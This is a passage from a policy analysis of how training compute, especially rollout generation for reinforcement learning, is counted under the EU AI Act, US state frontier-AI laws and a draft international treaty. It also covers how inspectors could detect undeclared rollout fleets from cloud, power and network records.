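The Commission's rule does not require that connection, because discarded samples count. A developer needs only the number of tokens the fleet processed for the run, which inference software can record as it runs. The difficulty the paper describes would be greater under a rule that counted only the data used in training, because the developer would have to separate the compute for kept samples from the rest.

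To count rollout compute on a fleet that also serves customers, a developer must record the purpose of each job. Logs of finished rollouts may also omit those that crashed or that the trainer cancelled. Reusing rollouts can lead to double counting. If a company generates 10 trillion tokens to train one model and later trains a second on the best of them, the rule, read literally, counts the full generation compute twice, once for each model. A study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, proposes a narrower rule that would count generated data only when it is closely connected to the current model.

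## An expert proposal to count data tied to the current model

In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla propose a way to measure the cumulative compute in Article 51(2). Heim also co-wrote the similarly titled 2024 paper with Koessler. The 2025 study does not represent the Commission's position. Erben and colleagues want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and recommend raising it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

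### The two questions

When it is unclear whether a computation belongs in the total, Erben and colleagues ask two questions:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create model-specific inputs that depend on the model's current state?

A computation counts if the answer to either question is yes. Pre-training and weight updates count because they change the parameters. Under the question about the model's state, work also counts if it produces training signals fitted to the current model. Examples are self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself, and active learning, in which the trainer chooses data according to the model's current performance. The proposal counts these inputs because they are hard to reuse. A standard dataset can serve any number of models, and nobody adds the compute used to produce it to each model's total.

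Erben and colleagues would therefore count the compute used to train a model on reusable synthetic data, but not the compute used to generate that data. They acknowledge that recital 111 of the AI Act, which the Commission's guidelines follow, suggests counting the generation compute too.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned entirely from self-play. For each position, its neural network suggested moves, and a search algorithm explored how the game might continue from them. The search usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. The network then trained to imitate the search's result, which made it stronger and improved the next search.

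Erben and colleagues estimate that generating one move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it took about 10¹¹. Generation took about 540 times as much compute as training, so a count limited to weight updates would include less than 0.2% of the total. By comparison, generation accounts for half of the reinforcement-learning compute in the example run.

All of AlphaGo Zero's self-play counts under the proposal, because each position was generated by the network's current state and used in its next update. The authors add that the positions would be much less useful for training a different model. They cite no experiment for this, and it is probably only partly true, because earlier Go programs had learned from records of human games, which did not depend on the state of any network.

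### Preference tuning

The authors' other case is Tülu 405B, a language model from the research institute AllenAI. Its developers used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers so that it comes to favor the better one. The procedure has four stages:

1. Several outside models and a frozen copy of the model itself, called the reference model, answer a set of prompts.
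2. Another capable model, such as GPT-4o, grades the answers, and the developer pairs better answers with worse ones.
3. The reference model reads the pairs, and the software records the probability it assigns to each answer.
4. The model in training reads the same pairs. The trainer compares its probabilities with the recorded ones and updates the weights.

Erben and colleagues would count only the last two stages, computing the reference model's probabilities and training. The prompts, answers and grades could help train other models, but the reference model's probabilities are useful only for this one. At 2N FLOP per token for the reference model and 6N for training, 150 million tokens take about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is about 1/80,000 of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the authors give for the original model's training. The reinforcement learning raised the average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2.

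The reference model's own answers depend on the model's state as much as a rollout does, so they seem to meet the current-state criterion. The proposal nevertheless classes them as reusable data, so reusability takes priority when the two criteria conflict. The criteria mostly agreed for AlphaGo Zero, but they often conflict for a language model, because a rollout comes from the current policy but is also text that a developer can store and use to train another model.

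There is still a reason to treat reinforcement learning differently from preference tuning: each update changes what the model generates next, whereas in preference tuning the model answers the prompts once, before the updates begin. In their annex, Erben and colleagues include reinforcement-learning loops in which a model's outputs determine its later training data. They also say they have limited insight into reinforcement learning for reasoning and would need more technical detail to give definitive guidance.

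### Applying the questions to a rollout fleet

A fresh rollout counts wherever the fleet is and whoever owns it, because neither question concerns location or ownership. Scoring the rollout also counts, because Erben and colleagues list rewards among the model-dependent training signals.

Discarded rollouts are harder to classify. The annex excludes computation whose outputs never enter a gradient calculation for the final model. On that reading, the example run's total falls by 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to exactly 10²⁵. But the active-learning example supports counting discarded rollouts, because a trainer that drops groups with identical rewards is choosing data according to the model's current performance.

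| Reading of the proposal | Example run's total |
|---|---|
| All fresh rollouts count, including discarded ones | 1.15 × 10²⁵ |
| Only rollouts used in updates count | 1.00 × 10²⁵ |
| Rollouts are reusable synthetic data and do not count | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |

The authors discuss filtering only for synthetic data. One developer may keep the best of 10 answers and another the best of 100, so they conclude that the compute used per kept sample is not consistent. They are right, but a developer that logs every token its fleet processes does not need a per-sample figure.

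Suppose the developer stores the 2.5 trillion kept tokens and later trains a second model of the same size on them. Generating the tokens does not count toward the second model, because they depended on the first model's state. Only rescoring and updating count, at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This avoids the double counting that a literal reading of the Commission's rule produces. However, if reusability determines whether data counts, the second use is evidence that the rollouts should not have counted for the first model either. A workable rule would have to settle whether rollouts count at the time the fleet generates them.

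The proposal gives stranger results when the data comes from a different model. If a finished model with a trillion parameters writes the example run's 10 trillion tokens, the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP it uses do not count, because other models could train on the same text. But Erben and colleagues count the compute of a teacher model that supplies soft labels, meaning probabilities for the possible next tokens. If the same large model reads the 2.5 trillion kept tokens of the policy's own rollouts and returns soft labels, it adds 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the total, although this is a quarter of the compute left out in the first case. Hugging Face points out that this method, on-policy distillation, has the same structure as GRPO, with the teacher's forward pass in place of the reward. Erben and colleagues list distillation among the problems they have not resolved.

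### How stale a rollout can be

A rollout fleet always lags behind the trainer, so the proposal needs some idea of how old a "current" state may be. In INTELLECT-2, rollouts were about 16 updates old when training on them began. According to Hugging Face, the training library open-instruct limits the lag to one step by default and eight in production. *RLAX* (2025), a paper on a training system for Google's TPU chips, reports that its main run accepted a staleness of up to 32 without slower learning per step. High staleness did slow learning in a test with a smaller model and only ten training samples.

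If training failed beyond some fixed lag, a rule could draw its line there. The experiments instead suggest that the tolerable lag depends on the other settings. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the number of updates between weight syncs and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. They used GRPO without any correction for staleness. The table gives the number of updates after which rewards collapsed for two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters:

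| Updates between weight syncs | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Training stayed stable when the sync interval multiplied by the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed when the product was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. This is probably because measuring staleness in updates ignores their size, and many small updates can change the policy less than a few large ones. In further runs with 32 updates between syncs, a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸ remained stable for about 1,400 updates, although 10⁻⁷ had failed after 320. Most settings had only one run, and the models were small, so the exact boundary would not transfer to a frontier model. But the results are good evidence against a legal cutoff at a fixed number of updates.

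Correcting for staleness extends the range of staleness that training can tolerate. *GAC* (2026) reports that its correction method, also called GAC, reached 53.7% accuracy with Qwen3-8B at a staleness of 16, compared with 53.8% for synchronous training. Other correction methods scored 4 to 5 points lower. At a staleness of 32, uncorrected GRPO collapsed while GAC remained stable. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports a more gradual effect on Qwen3-8B-Base. Raising the number of updates per batch of rollouts from 4 to 16 reduced accuracy with every algorithm, but 80% to 95% of the tokens still passed a test of whether they fitted the updated policy.

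Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, went much further with μ-GRPO, which generates rollouts in a few large batches and makes hundreds or thousands of updates from each. It allows a wider range of ratios between a token's current and original probability than standard GRPO does, so stale tokens still contribute to the update. Unlike standard GRPO, it also drops a below-average response once any of its tokens has become extremely improbable under the current policy. The policy would almost never write the text up to and including such a token, and Tian et al. traced the collapse of training to updates on the text that follows it.

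Every run in the next table trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 4,096 updates:

| Method | Batches of rollouts | Updates per batch | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 1,024 | 4 | 47.3% |
| GRPO without the changes | 4 | 1,024 | 41.8% |
| μ-GRPO | 8 | 512 | 47.3% |
| μ-GRPO | 4 | 1,024 | 48.0% |
| μ-GRPO | 2 | 2,048 | 46.1% |
| μ-GRPO | 1 | 4,096 | 45.7% |

With four batches, μ-GRPO matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models, but on Qwen3-8B-Base it scored 48.2% against 50.3%. The method also worked when a fleet and a trainer ran at the same time, with accuracy of 47.7% at a maximum lag of 1,024 and 47.9% at a lag of four. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and most tests used mathematics. On programming tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.6% with μ-GRPO and 39.3% with GRPO. Tian and colleagues reported results from each run's best checkpoint, which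 can hide a later decline.

The findings conflict on M2PO, an earlier correction. In Tian and colleagues' test on the same model, it came within half a point of standard GRPO at a staleness of 1,024. In *GAC*, it fell clearly below synchronous training at a staleness of only 16. Differences in models and settings may explain this, but a regulator could not derive one limit from such results.

The single-batch run poses the biggest problem for the proposal. All its rollouts came from the model before its first update, so a developer could have generated them months earlier and stored them as a dataset. Its accuracy was 1.6 points lower than with standard GRPO. If the developer of the example run used a single batch too, it could claim that its rollouts were reusable synthetic data and report 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The drop in accuracy would probably be larger in a long frontier run, because the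 starting model could not solve many of the problems that later versions learn from. But using several large batches might recover much of the lost accuracy.

A simpler rule would depend on which model generated a rollout and for what purpose. It could count any rollout, however old, that an earlier version of the model generated for the model's own training. This would also count the reference model's answers in the Tülu case, which Erben and colleagues leave out.

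### The 20% rule

To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let providers leave operations out of detailed tracking if together they use less than 20% of training compute. The authority could still require a provider to count a particular technique. The 20% threshold is based on measurement error. For 23 models, estimates from chip time differed from estimates from parameters and tokens by a factor of 1.4 on average. The geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product) differs from each by a factor of about 1.18, which Erben and colleagues round up to 20%.

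Rollouts are 17% of the example run's total, so its developer could leave them untracked. It would then report 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. Reflection might also be able to leave Beam's rollouts untracked, since they are about 14% of that run's combined compute by the rough estimate.

The exemption covers all untracked work combined, and rollouts plus rescoring already come to 22% of the example run. Generating 12 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion, with the extra ones discarded, would also push the rollouts alone just over 20%. The developer also has to certify that the untracked share is small enough, which requires estimating the rollouts anyway.

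Erben and colleagues argue that an error of this size seldom matters because thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten. That is reasonable for most models, but near the threshold an omission is worse than measurement error, because it always lowers the total and the provider chooses what to omit. A run of nearly 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP could appear to be below 10²⁵.

The proposal would also require providers to make both kinds of estimate and use their geometric mean, which could catch the omission. If the chip-time estimate covers the fleet and the other omits rollouts, the example run comes to about 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold. But according to the proposal, chip time is difficult to measure when a developer has no access to the hardware. A developer that rents a remote fleet, where rollouts are easiest to overlook, might include only its own trainer. Both estimates would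 then give 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and comparing them would not reveal the omission.

### Whether to count rollouts at all

A compute threshold is useful only if models with higher totals tend to be more capable. A count that excluded generation would miss almost all the computation behind AlphaGo Zero's skill, which went into self-play. The evidence for language models is less clear. Erben and colleagues observe that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training used about 20% of its compute but brought disproportionately large gains, though they caution that this is a single case. It suggests that omitting this stage would miss an important source of capability, and that a FLOP spent there doesn't add the same capability as one spent on pre-training. Many rollouts also contribute nothing to the model's learning, as the experiments on stopping them early showed.

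The proportion of compute used for rollouts varies widely, from well under 1% for Mellum 2 to perhaps 14% for Beam. Leaving rollouts out could therefore change which models have the highest totals. This is a strong reason to count them when a threshold is meant to identify the top models.

Counting them also makes different training methods more comparable. Suppose a second developer has the example run's model write the same 10 trillion tokens before any further training, then fine-tunes it on the best quarter without rescoring. The Commission's rule gives 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the original run and 1.10 × 10²⁵ for the second developer's. Under the proposal, the original run's total can be as high as 1.15 × 10²⁵, while the second developer's is 9 × 10²⁴.

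The authors want to avoid a different inconsistency, in which a rule favors developers that buy synthetic data over those that generate it themselves. They also point out that text written by people adds no generation compute to a model's total. This is a good argument for leaving general-purpose datasets out of the count, but it is weaker for rollouts, which come from the developer's own policy even when another company runs the machines.

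Compute is also much easier to trace for a rollout fleet, which runs one known model, than for UltraFeedback, a preference-tuning dataset with answers from 17 models. Many of those models are closed and their compute is unknown, so nobody could trace it reliably. The proposal advises against definitions that exclude particular techniques, because measurements of chip time cannot distinguish between techniques run on the same machines. That advice favors counting all the compute a dedicated fleet uses.

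Any definition also gives developers a reason to change their methods. Erben and colleagues warn that a compute rule may discourage techniques that need a lot of compute now but would be valuable later, and reinforcement learning on hard problems could be one of them. Leaving out reusable data would instead encourage developers to move work from fresh rollouts into stored ones. Tian and colleagues found that using four large batches usually did not reduce accuracy and made training about 1.5 times as fast on average. Some developers might adopt the method for its speed alone, and one close to the threshold would also benefit from a lower declared total. Counting every rollout that a model generates for its own training would remove that advantage, but a developer could still have a different model generate the data. The Commission's rule also counts that data unless it is public.

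## Compute limits in US state laws and in a draft treaty

The European Commission counts rollouts because they fit its description of synthetic data. Laws in California, New York and Illinois name reinforcement learning as part of training but do not mention generated data. Their threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and a developer whose model exceeds it must publish documents and report safety incidents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty that would set far lower limits and forbid training runs that exceed them.

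### What the three state laws count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model. Because integer operations count, a developer can't lower the total by generating rollouts in an integer format.

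The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses the same wording. So does the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which predates the bill's enactment. Latham & Watkins' law firm summary, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, gives the same definition for the Act. The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

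New York's original law addressed generated data through its distillation clause. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the law covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute, as well as any model distilled from one of them. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes distillation as including training a smaller model on a larger one's output. The amendment removed the cost condition and the distillation clause.

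| | California | New York | Illinois (engrossed text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Names reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions generated data | No | No longer | No |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

### Whether generation counts

Generating rollouts probably counts under all three laws, though none of them settles the question. The definition covers "computing for" reinforcement learning, which can't run without rollouts. The wording doesn't require a rollout to reach a weight update, so discarded rollouts fit it as well as kept ones. The total also "shall include" the listed work, which leaves room for unlisted work.

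A developer could reply that only operations that change the weights train a model. The definition groups reinforcement learning with "other material modifications", and generating text does not modify the model. The EU's recital 111 names synthetic data generation, and the state legislatures, writing later, did not copy that language. But this reading would probably also exclude rescoring, which is a routine part of a training step. The developer would have to split each step into operations that count and those that don't, and nothing in the statutes suggests that the legislatures wanted that.

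Multiplying every figure in the example run by ten brings it close to the state threshold:

| Reading of the definition | Total | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| All generation counts | 1.15 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Only rollouts used in updates count | 1.00 × 10²⁶ | No, because the total must exceed 10²⁶ |
| Generation does not count | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | No |

The statutes give no method for estimating the total and no margin of error, whereas the European Commission allows 30%.

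The words "computing for" suggest that whether compute counts depends on its purpose. When a model learns from live customer use, the developer generates each answer mainly to serve the customer, so generating the trillions of tokens that never reach the trainer is hard to describe as computing for reinforcement learning. It is uncertain whether generating the answers that the trainer does use would count.

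The state laws are weakest when a different model generates the training data. If a finished model with a trillion parameters generates the enlarged example run's tokens, it uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the threshold. The Commission would count this compute unless the data was public. Under the state definition, a regulator would have to argue that compute used to generate a dataset counts toward the fine-tuning that later uses it, which stretches the wording. If that argument failed, the total would be at most 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the threshold. New York's original distillation clause could still have covered the new model if the larger model was a frontier model and the smaller one had similar capabilities.

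### Who has to report

California and New York place the duties on frontier developers, which they define by the computing power a person "has used, or intends to use" to train a model. A developer can use machines it doesn't own, so compute on a rented fleet should count toward the developer that rented it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only host other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York, which would normally exempt a supplier like Fireworks AI. Because intended compute counts, a developer that has begun pre-training and plans a large reinforcement-learning stage can have duties before its fleet generates any rollouts.

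The New York and Illinois legislation defines a person to include a group of persons acting in concert. If 1,000 volunteers and a developer together exceed 10²⁶ operations, a regulator could therefore treat them as one person, even in a network like SAPO's that has no coordinator. California's SB 53 has no such definition of its own.

New York's Act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If generating rollouts is part of developing a model, an inference fleet in New York could bring the model under the Act even if the trainer is elsewhere. This would seldom matter, since most large developers offer their models in the state anyway.

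There is a gap when two companies share a run. Suppose one company pre-trains the enlarged example run's model with 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and another does the reinforcement learning with 4 × 10²⁵, including rollouts. The total is 1.15 × 10²⁶, so the finished model is a frontier model if generation counts. But neither company has itself used more than 10²⁶, so on a literal reading the model has no frontier developer. A regulator could answer that the definition expressly includes the original training run, so the second company must count the first one's compute as its own. Illinois' wording, which covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", leaves the same doubt.

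### Industry practice before large-scale reinforcement learning

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, published its own counting principles in 2024. Its *Issue Brief* does not mention rollouts or generated data, which is unsurprising because pre-training took nearly all the compute at the time. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* warns that regulatory frameworks still often fail to account for synthetic data and reasoning post-training.

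Some of the Forum's principles are still relevant to rollouts. It recommends leaving out discarded versions or branches of a model, because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. A developer might argue the same about discarded rollouts and subtract 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the enlarged example run, which would reduce the total to exactly 10²⁶. The comparison is weak, because the developer could have made the final model without the discarded branch but not without generating the discarded rollouts.

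Like the Commission, the Forum excludes recomputation done to save memory. It reasons that these operations don't make the model more capable. By that reasoning, rollouts should count, since the model gets its training signal from them. Beam's fleet reprocessed the earlier context of its rollouts after each weight sync. The exclusion wouldn't cover that work, because its purpose was to replace results from old weights with results from new ones.

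Another principle accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, as the Commission's consultation draft does. Under this principle, the developer of a model like Mellum 2 could leave its rollouts out of the count, but the developer of the example run could not.

For a quick first estimate, the Frontier Model Forum accepts multiplying chip-days by the chip's peak speed. This overestimates the compute of a rollout fleet, which uses little of that speed. For the enlarged example run, the method gives 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost four times the true total. Where precision matters, the Forum prefers a calculation from the model's architecture, which for generation means counting tokens.

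### Who could settle the question

California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but it can only advise. The legislature dropped a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. In New York, a new office within the Department of Financial Services administers the RAISE Act and can adopt rules to implement it, which could include a rule on how to count rollouts. Illinois's emergency management agency must publish reports with any updates it recommends, starting by 2029.

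The California Legislature told a state department to favor definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. The last two goals conflict somewhat. Leaving rollouts out would make compute easier to forecast, because a developer may not know in advance how many rollouts it will need. But outsiders can verify a count of all rollouts more easily than a count of those kept for training, because the company that runs the fleet can confirm the total.

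Illinois will also require large frontier developers to hire independent auditors from 2028 to check their compliance with the safety framework and transparency rules. A company that stayed below 10²⁶ by leaving out its rollouts would not have to hire an auditor unless it had another model above the threshold, so without such a model the audit can't catch the omission that matters most here.

### The draft treaty's limits

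Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers can make superintelligence safe. The idea of a compute cap by treaty is older. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already drafted a moratorium modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues give numerical limits:

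- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the coalition prohibits the training run.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, the developer needs neither.
- Post-training has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP.
- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility.

Many existing models were trained with more compute than these limits. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. They call the limits best guesses, open to negotiation, and set them low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

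The example run would be illegal under any count, since its pre-training alone takes 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller versions with the same proportions show where rollouts matter:

| Size of the example run | Total without rollouts | Total with rollouts | Reinforcement learning without rollouts | Reinforcement learning with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.15 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
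| One tenth | 9.5 × 10²³ | 1.15 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²³ |
| One twenty-fifth | 3.8 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²² | 1.6 × 10²³ |

At one tenth of its original size, the example run exceeds the overall limit only if rollouts are counted, but its reinforcement learning exceeds the post-training limit either way. At one twenty-fifth, the run is well under the overall limit and exceeds the post-training limit only if rollouts are counted. Counting rollouts matters more for the post-training limit because generation makes up half of the run's reinforcement-learning compute but only a sixth of its total compute.

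If generating rollouts didn't count toward the post-training limit, the limit would hardly restrict the fleet. By the formula used for the example run, generation takes 1/(4k) times as much compute as rescoring and updating, where k is the share of rollouts that the trainer keeps. A trainer that kept one rollout in 100 could stay at the limit of 10²³ FLOP while its fleet used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the treaty allows for an entire training run.

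### Training or permitted inference

The coalition's inspectors would first check whether chips are running existing AIs or training new ones, because the treaty is meant to preserve the use of existing AIs and restrict the training of new ones. A remote rollout fleet fits neither description well. Its machines only run inference and never compute a gradient, but the model they run is not an existing AI in the ordinary sense, because the trainer replaces it every few minutes.

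The purpose of the agreement favors treating the fleet as part of training. Scher and colleagues want to stop capabilities from advancing, and they set the limit in total training FLOP, not FLOP spent on weight updates. They also warn that a method that made much better use of inference or fine-tuning would threaten the agreement. But they write that their framework focuses on training and that controls on inference would be more invasive. A government that wanted to protect its developers could cite that passage to argue that the limit doesn't cover inference sites.

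For comparison, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes ways to block training runs above a threshold, uses slightly different wording and explains total compute as the FLOP used during training. A fleet generates rollouts while training is under way, so on a plain reading its operations count, whatever kind they are. The phrase is a passing explanation rather than treaty language, and it would not cover rollouts that a developer generated before training.

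The drafters could instead let inference sites run only fixed, registered versions of a model. Any site that loaded a new version would have to declare which training run that version belonged to. This rule would catch fleets like those of INTELLECT-2, Composer 2 and Beam, which all needed frequent new weights. It would miss a fleet that generated all its rollouts from the starting model, as in Tian and colleagues' single-batch run. A developer could generate such a batch with an existing open model at a site permitted to run inference, then move the files to a trainer.

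A definition based on purpose would close that gap by counting all compute that generates data for training a model, whether or not the weights are changing at the time. Inspectors would find purpose harder to check than a version number, but they could check it from the trainer's side. The draft already requires approval for medium-scale training and restricts it to approved methods. The coalition could approve reinforcement learning only if the developer declares the source of every rollout and the compute used to generate it.

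### Rollouts from small clusters

The 16-chip limit is based on the assumption that a serious training run needs thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. This assumption holds better for trainers than for rollout fleets, because a fleet's sites don't have to exchange data with one another.

If the example is scaled down to one twenty-fifth of its size, generation takes 8 × 10²² FLOP. A cluster of 16 H100s running at 10% of its peak performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and would need 19 months. Ten such clusters in different places would need about two months, and each could stay outside the monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so all ten clusters would cost around $5 million. The trainer could operate in a monitored facility and declare 8 × 10²² FLOP, which is under the post-training limit.

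The developer has broken the treaty only if generation counts, and inspectors who look only at the trainer's chips would miss the violation. Consumer machines make the problem harder. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them, and Pluralis has already generated rollouts on Macs. A fleet of Macs would be slow for larger models, but the example suggests that the limit on chips can't replace a clear rule on rollouts. The trainer is the better place to apply that rule, because every useful rollout has to arrive there.

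### What a wrong count costs

Under the state laws, a developer can handle the ambiguity with little extra work by assuming that rollouts count. A smaller frontier developer must then publish a report with basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and must report serious incidents. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue also needs a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. The California Legislature found that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. The fines apply only to these larger companies, and many of them probably have other models above 10²⁶ anyway.

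The state laws use the threshold as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend. If a model crosses it only because discarded rollouts were counted, closer evaluation can show that the model poses little risk. An undercount is more serious, because the public and the state may get no report on a capable model. The law would still have allowed the developer to train and release that model if the compute had been counted correctly.

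The treaty leaves much less room for error. Counting too much compute would forbid a run that the parties meant to allow, and no later evaluation could make it permissible. If the count were too low, the treaty would permit the kind of progress it exists to prevent, and Scher and colleagues think a single failure could be irreversible. It would also be dangerous for governments to read the treaty differently. If China counted remote rollouts and the United States didn't, China could see an American violation even though both countries were following their own readings in good faith. The draft has a dispute process, but its enforcement measures begin with diplomacy and sanctions and can extend to disrupting another country's AI development.

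The parties should therefore decide how to count rollouts before they agree on the numerical limits. Counting every rollout, including discarded ones, fits the treaty's cautious approach, though it would leave less compute for permitted work. For a run with the example's proportions, it would halve the updating a developer could do under the post-training limit. If the parties found that too strict, they could raise the limit. Excluding rollouts would also relax the limit, but it would do so most for developers that generate many rollouts and keep few of them.

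## Linking the two sites from cloud, power and network records

A rule that counts rollouts works only if an inspector can find the machines that generated them. Suppose the developer of the example run declares one site, where it pre-trained the model and then used 970 chips for 60 days of reinforcement learning. It reports 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and no rollout fleet. Elsewhere, a cloud company rents 3,900 chips to a customer that claims to run a chatbot. The inspector suspects these chips generated the rollouts but can't examine the hardware or read the customer's code. The evidence therefore has to come from records that cloud companies, network operators and power meters already produce.

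### What cloud companies already record

For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies and read providers' privacy policies to find out what providers know about their customers' work.

| Record | Do providers hold it? | Use to the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, IP addresses, access times | Yes, but customers can falsify much of it | May show that one company rents both sites |
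| Number and type of chips, hours rented | Yes, and customers can hardly alter it | Limits how much compute each site could have performed |
| Data entering and leaving the site | Yes | May show that the sites exchanged data |
| Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | May show what kind of work the chips did |
| How busy each chip and its memory were | Some do | Narrows the compute estimate |
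| Code, data and training settings | No | Would show the purpose of the work |

The inspector would start with the billing records because they are the hardest to falsify. If each of the 3,900 chips has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the suspect site could have performed at most 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 60 days, ten times what the example run's fleet performed. Measuring chip use would give a more accurate figure, but the inspector could not tell from even an exact count what the operations were for.

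Heim, Fist and colleagues expected large training runs in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between servers and little traffic to the outside. Reinforcement learning with a remote fleet doesn't fit this profile well. The example run's trainer has under 1,000 chips in this phase and exchanges data with the fleet day and night. The fleet's servers don't combine gradients, so the traffic between them resembles that of any site serving customers.

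### Matching the trainer's tokens to a generator

A trainer can't learn from rollouts that no machine has generated, so its own size implies a minimum size for the fleet. The inspector can estimate that minimum in four steps:

1. At 40% of peak, 970 chips perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 60 days.
2. Rescoring and updating take 8N FLOP per token, or 8 × 10¹¹ for a model with 100 billion parameters. The trainer therefore used about 2.5 trillion tokens.
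3. Generating those tokens takes 2N FLOP each, or 5 × 10²³ in total.
4. At 10% of peak, that is 60 days' work for about 970 chips.

The developer's declaration therefore omits at least 1.4 million GPU-hours of generation. The suspect site could have supplied them, since it has four times the minimum capacity needed.

The result depends heavily on the assumed utilization. If the inspector knows only that the trainer ran at 20% to 50% of peak and the fleet at 5% to 20%, the minimum could be anywhere from about 240 to 2,400 chips. A reliable count of the tokens the trainer used would narrow the range to 480–1,900 chips.

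Even with exact figures, the test covers only the tokens that the trainer kept. A site with 3,900 chips could have spent all its time generating rollouts, three-quarters of which the trainer discarded. It could equally have spent a quarter of its time on rollouts and the rest serving customers. The rollouts took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the first case and 5 × 10²³ in the second.

The developer could also have an honest explanation for the missing fleet. It may have used each rollout for several updates, which reduces the number of tokens it needed, or trained on text it had stored earlier. The trainer's chips may also have generated rollouts between updates. If the inspector can rule out these explanations, the test shows that a fleet existed but not where, because many sites besides the suspect one could be the right size.

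The test can still reveal an omission that a comparison of total compute would miss. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare a developer's hardware-based and parameter-based estimates with each other and with an estimate based on energy use. They would treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence of a violation, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Leaving out the example run's rollouts changes the total by a factor of only 1.2 in FLOP and 1.8 in GPU-hours.

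### Traffic between the sites

If the suspect site generated the rollouts, it probably sent them to the trainer over a network and received weight deltas in return. Cloud companies meter the data that enters and leaves their clusters. Heim, Fist and colleagues point out that the amount and timing of this traffic can help show whether outside machines took part in a training run.

For the example run, assume eight bytes per token and a 4-gigabyte delta every five minutes, which matches the shortest steps in Composer 2's training:

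| Data | Total in 60 days | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts, sent to the trainer | 80 terabytes | 15 megabytes per second |
| Only the rollouts the trainer keeps | 20 terabytes | 4 megabytes per second |
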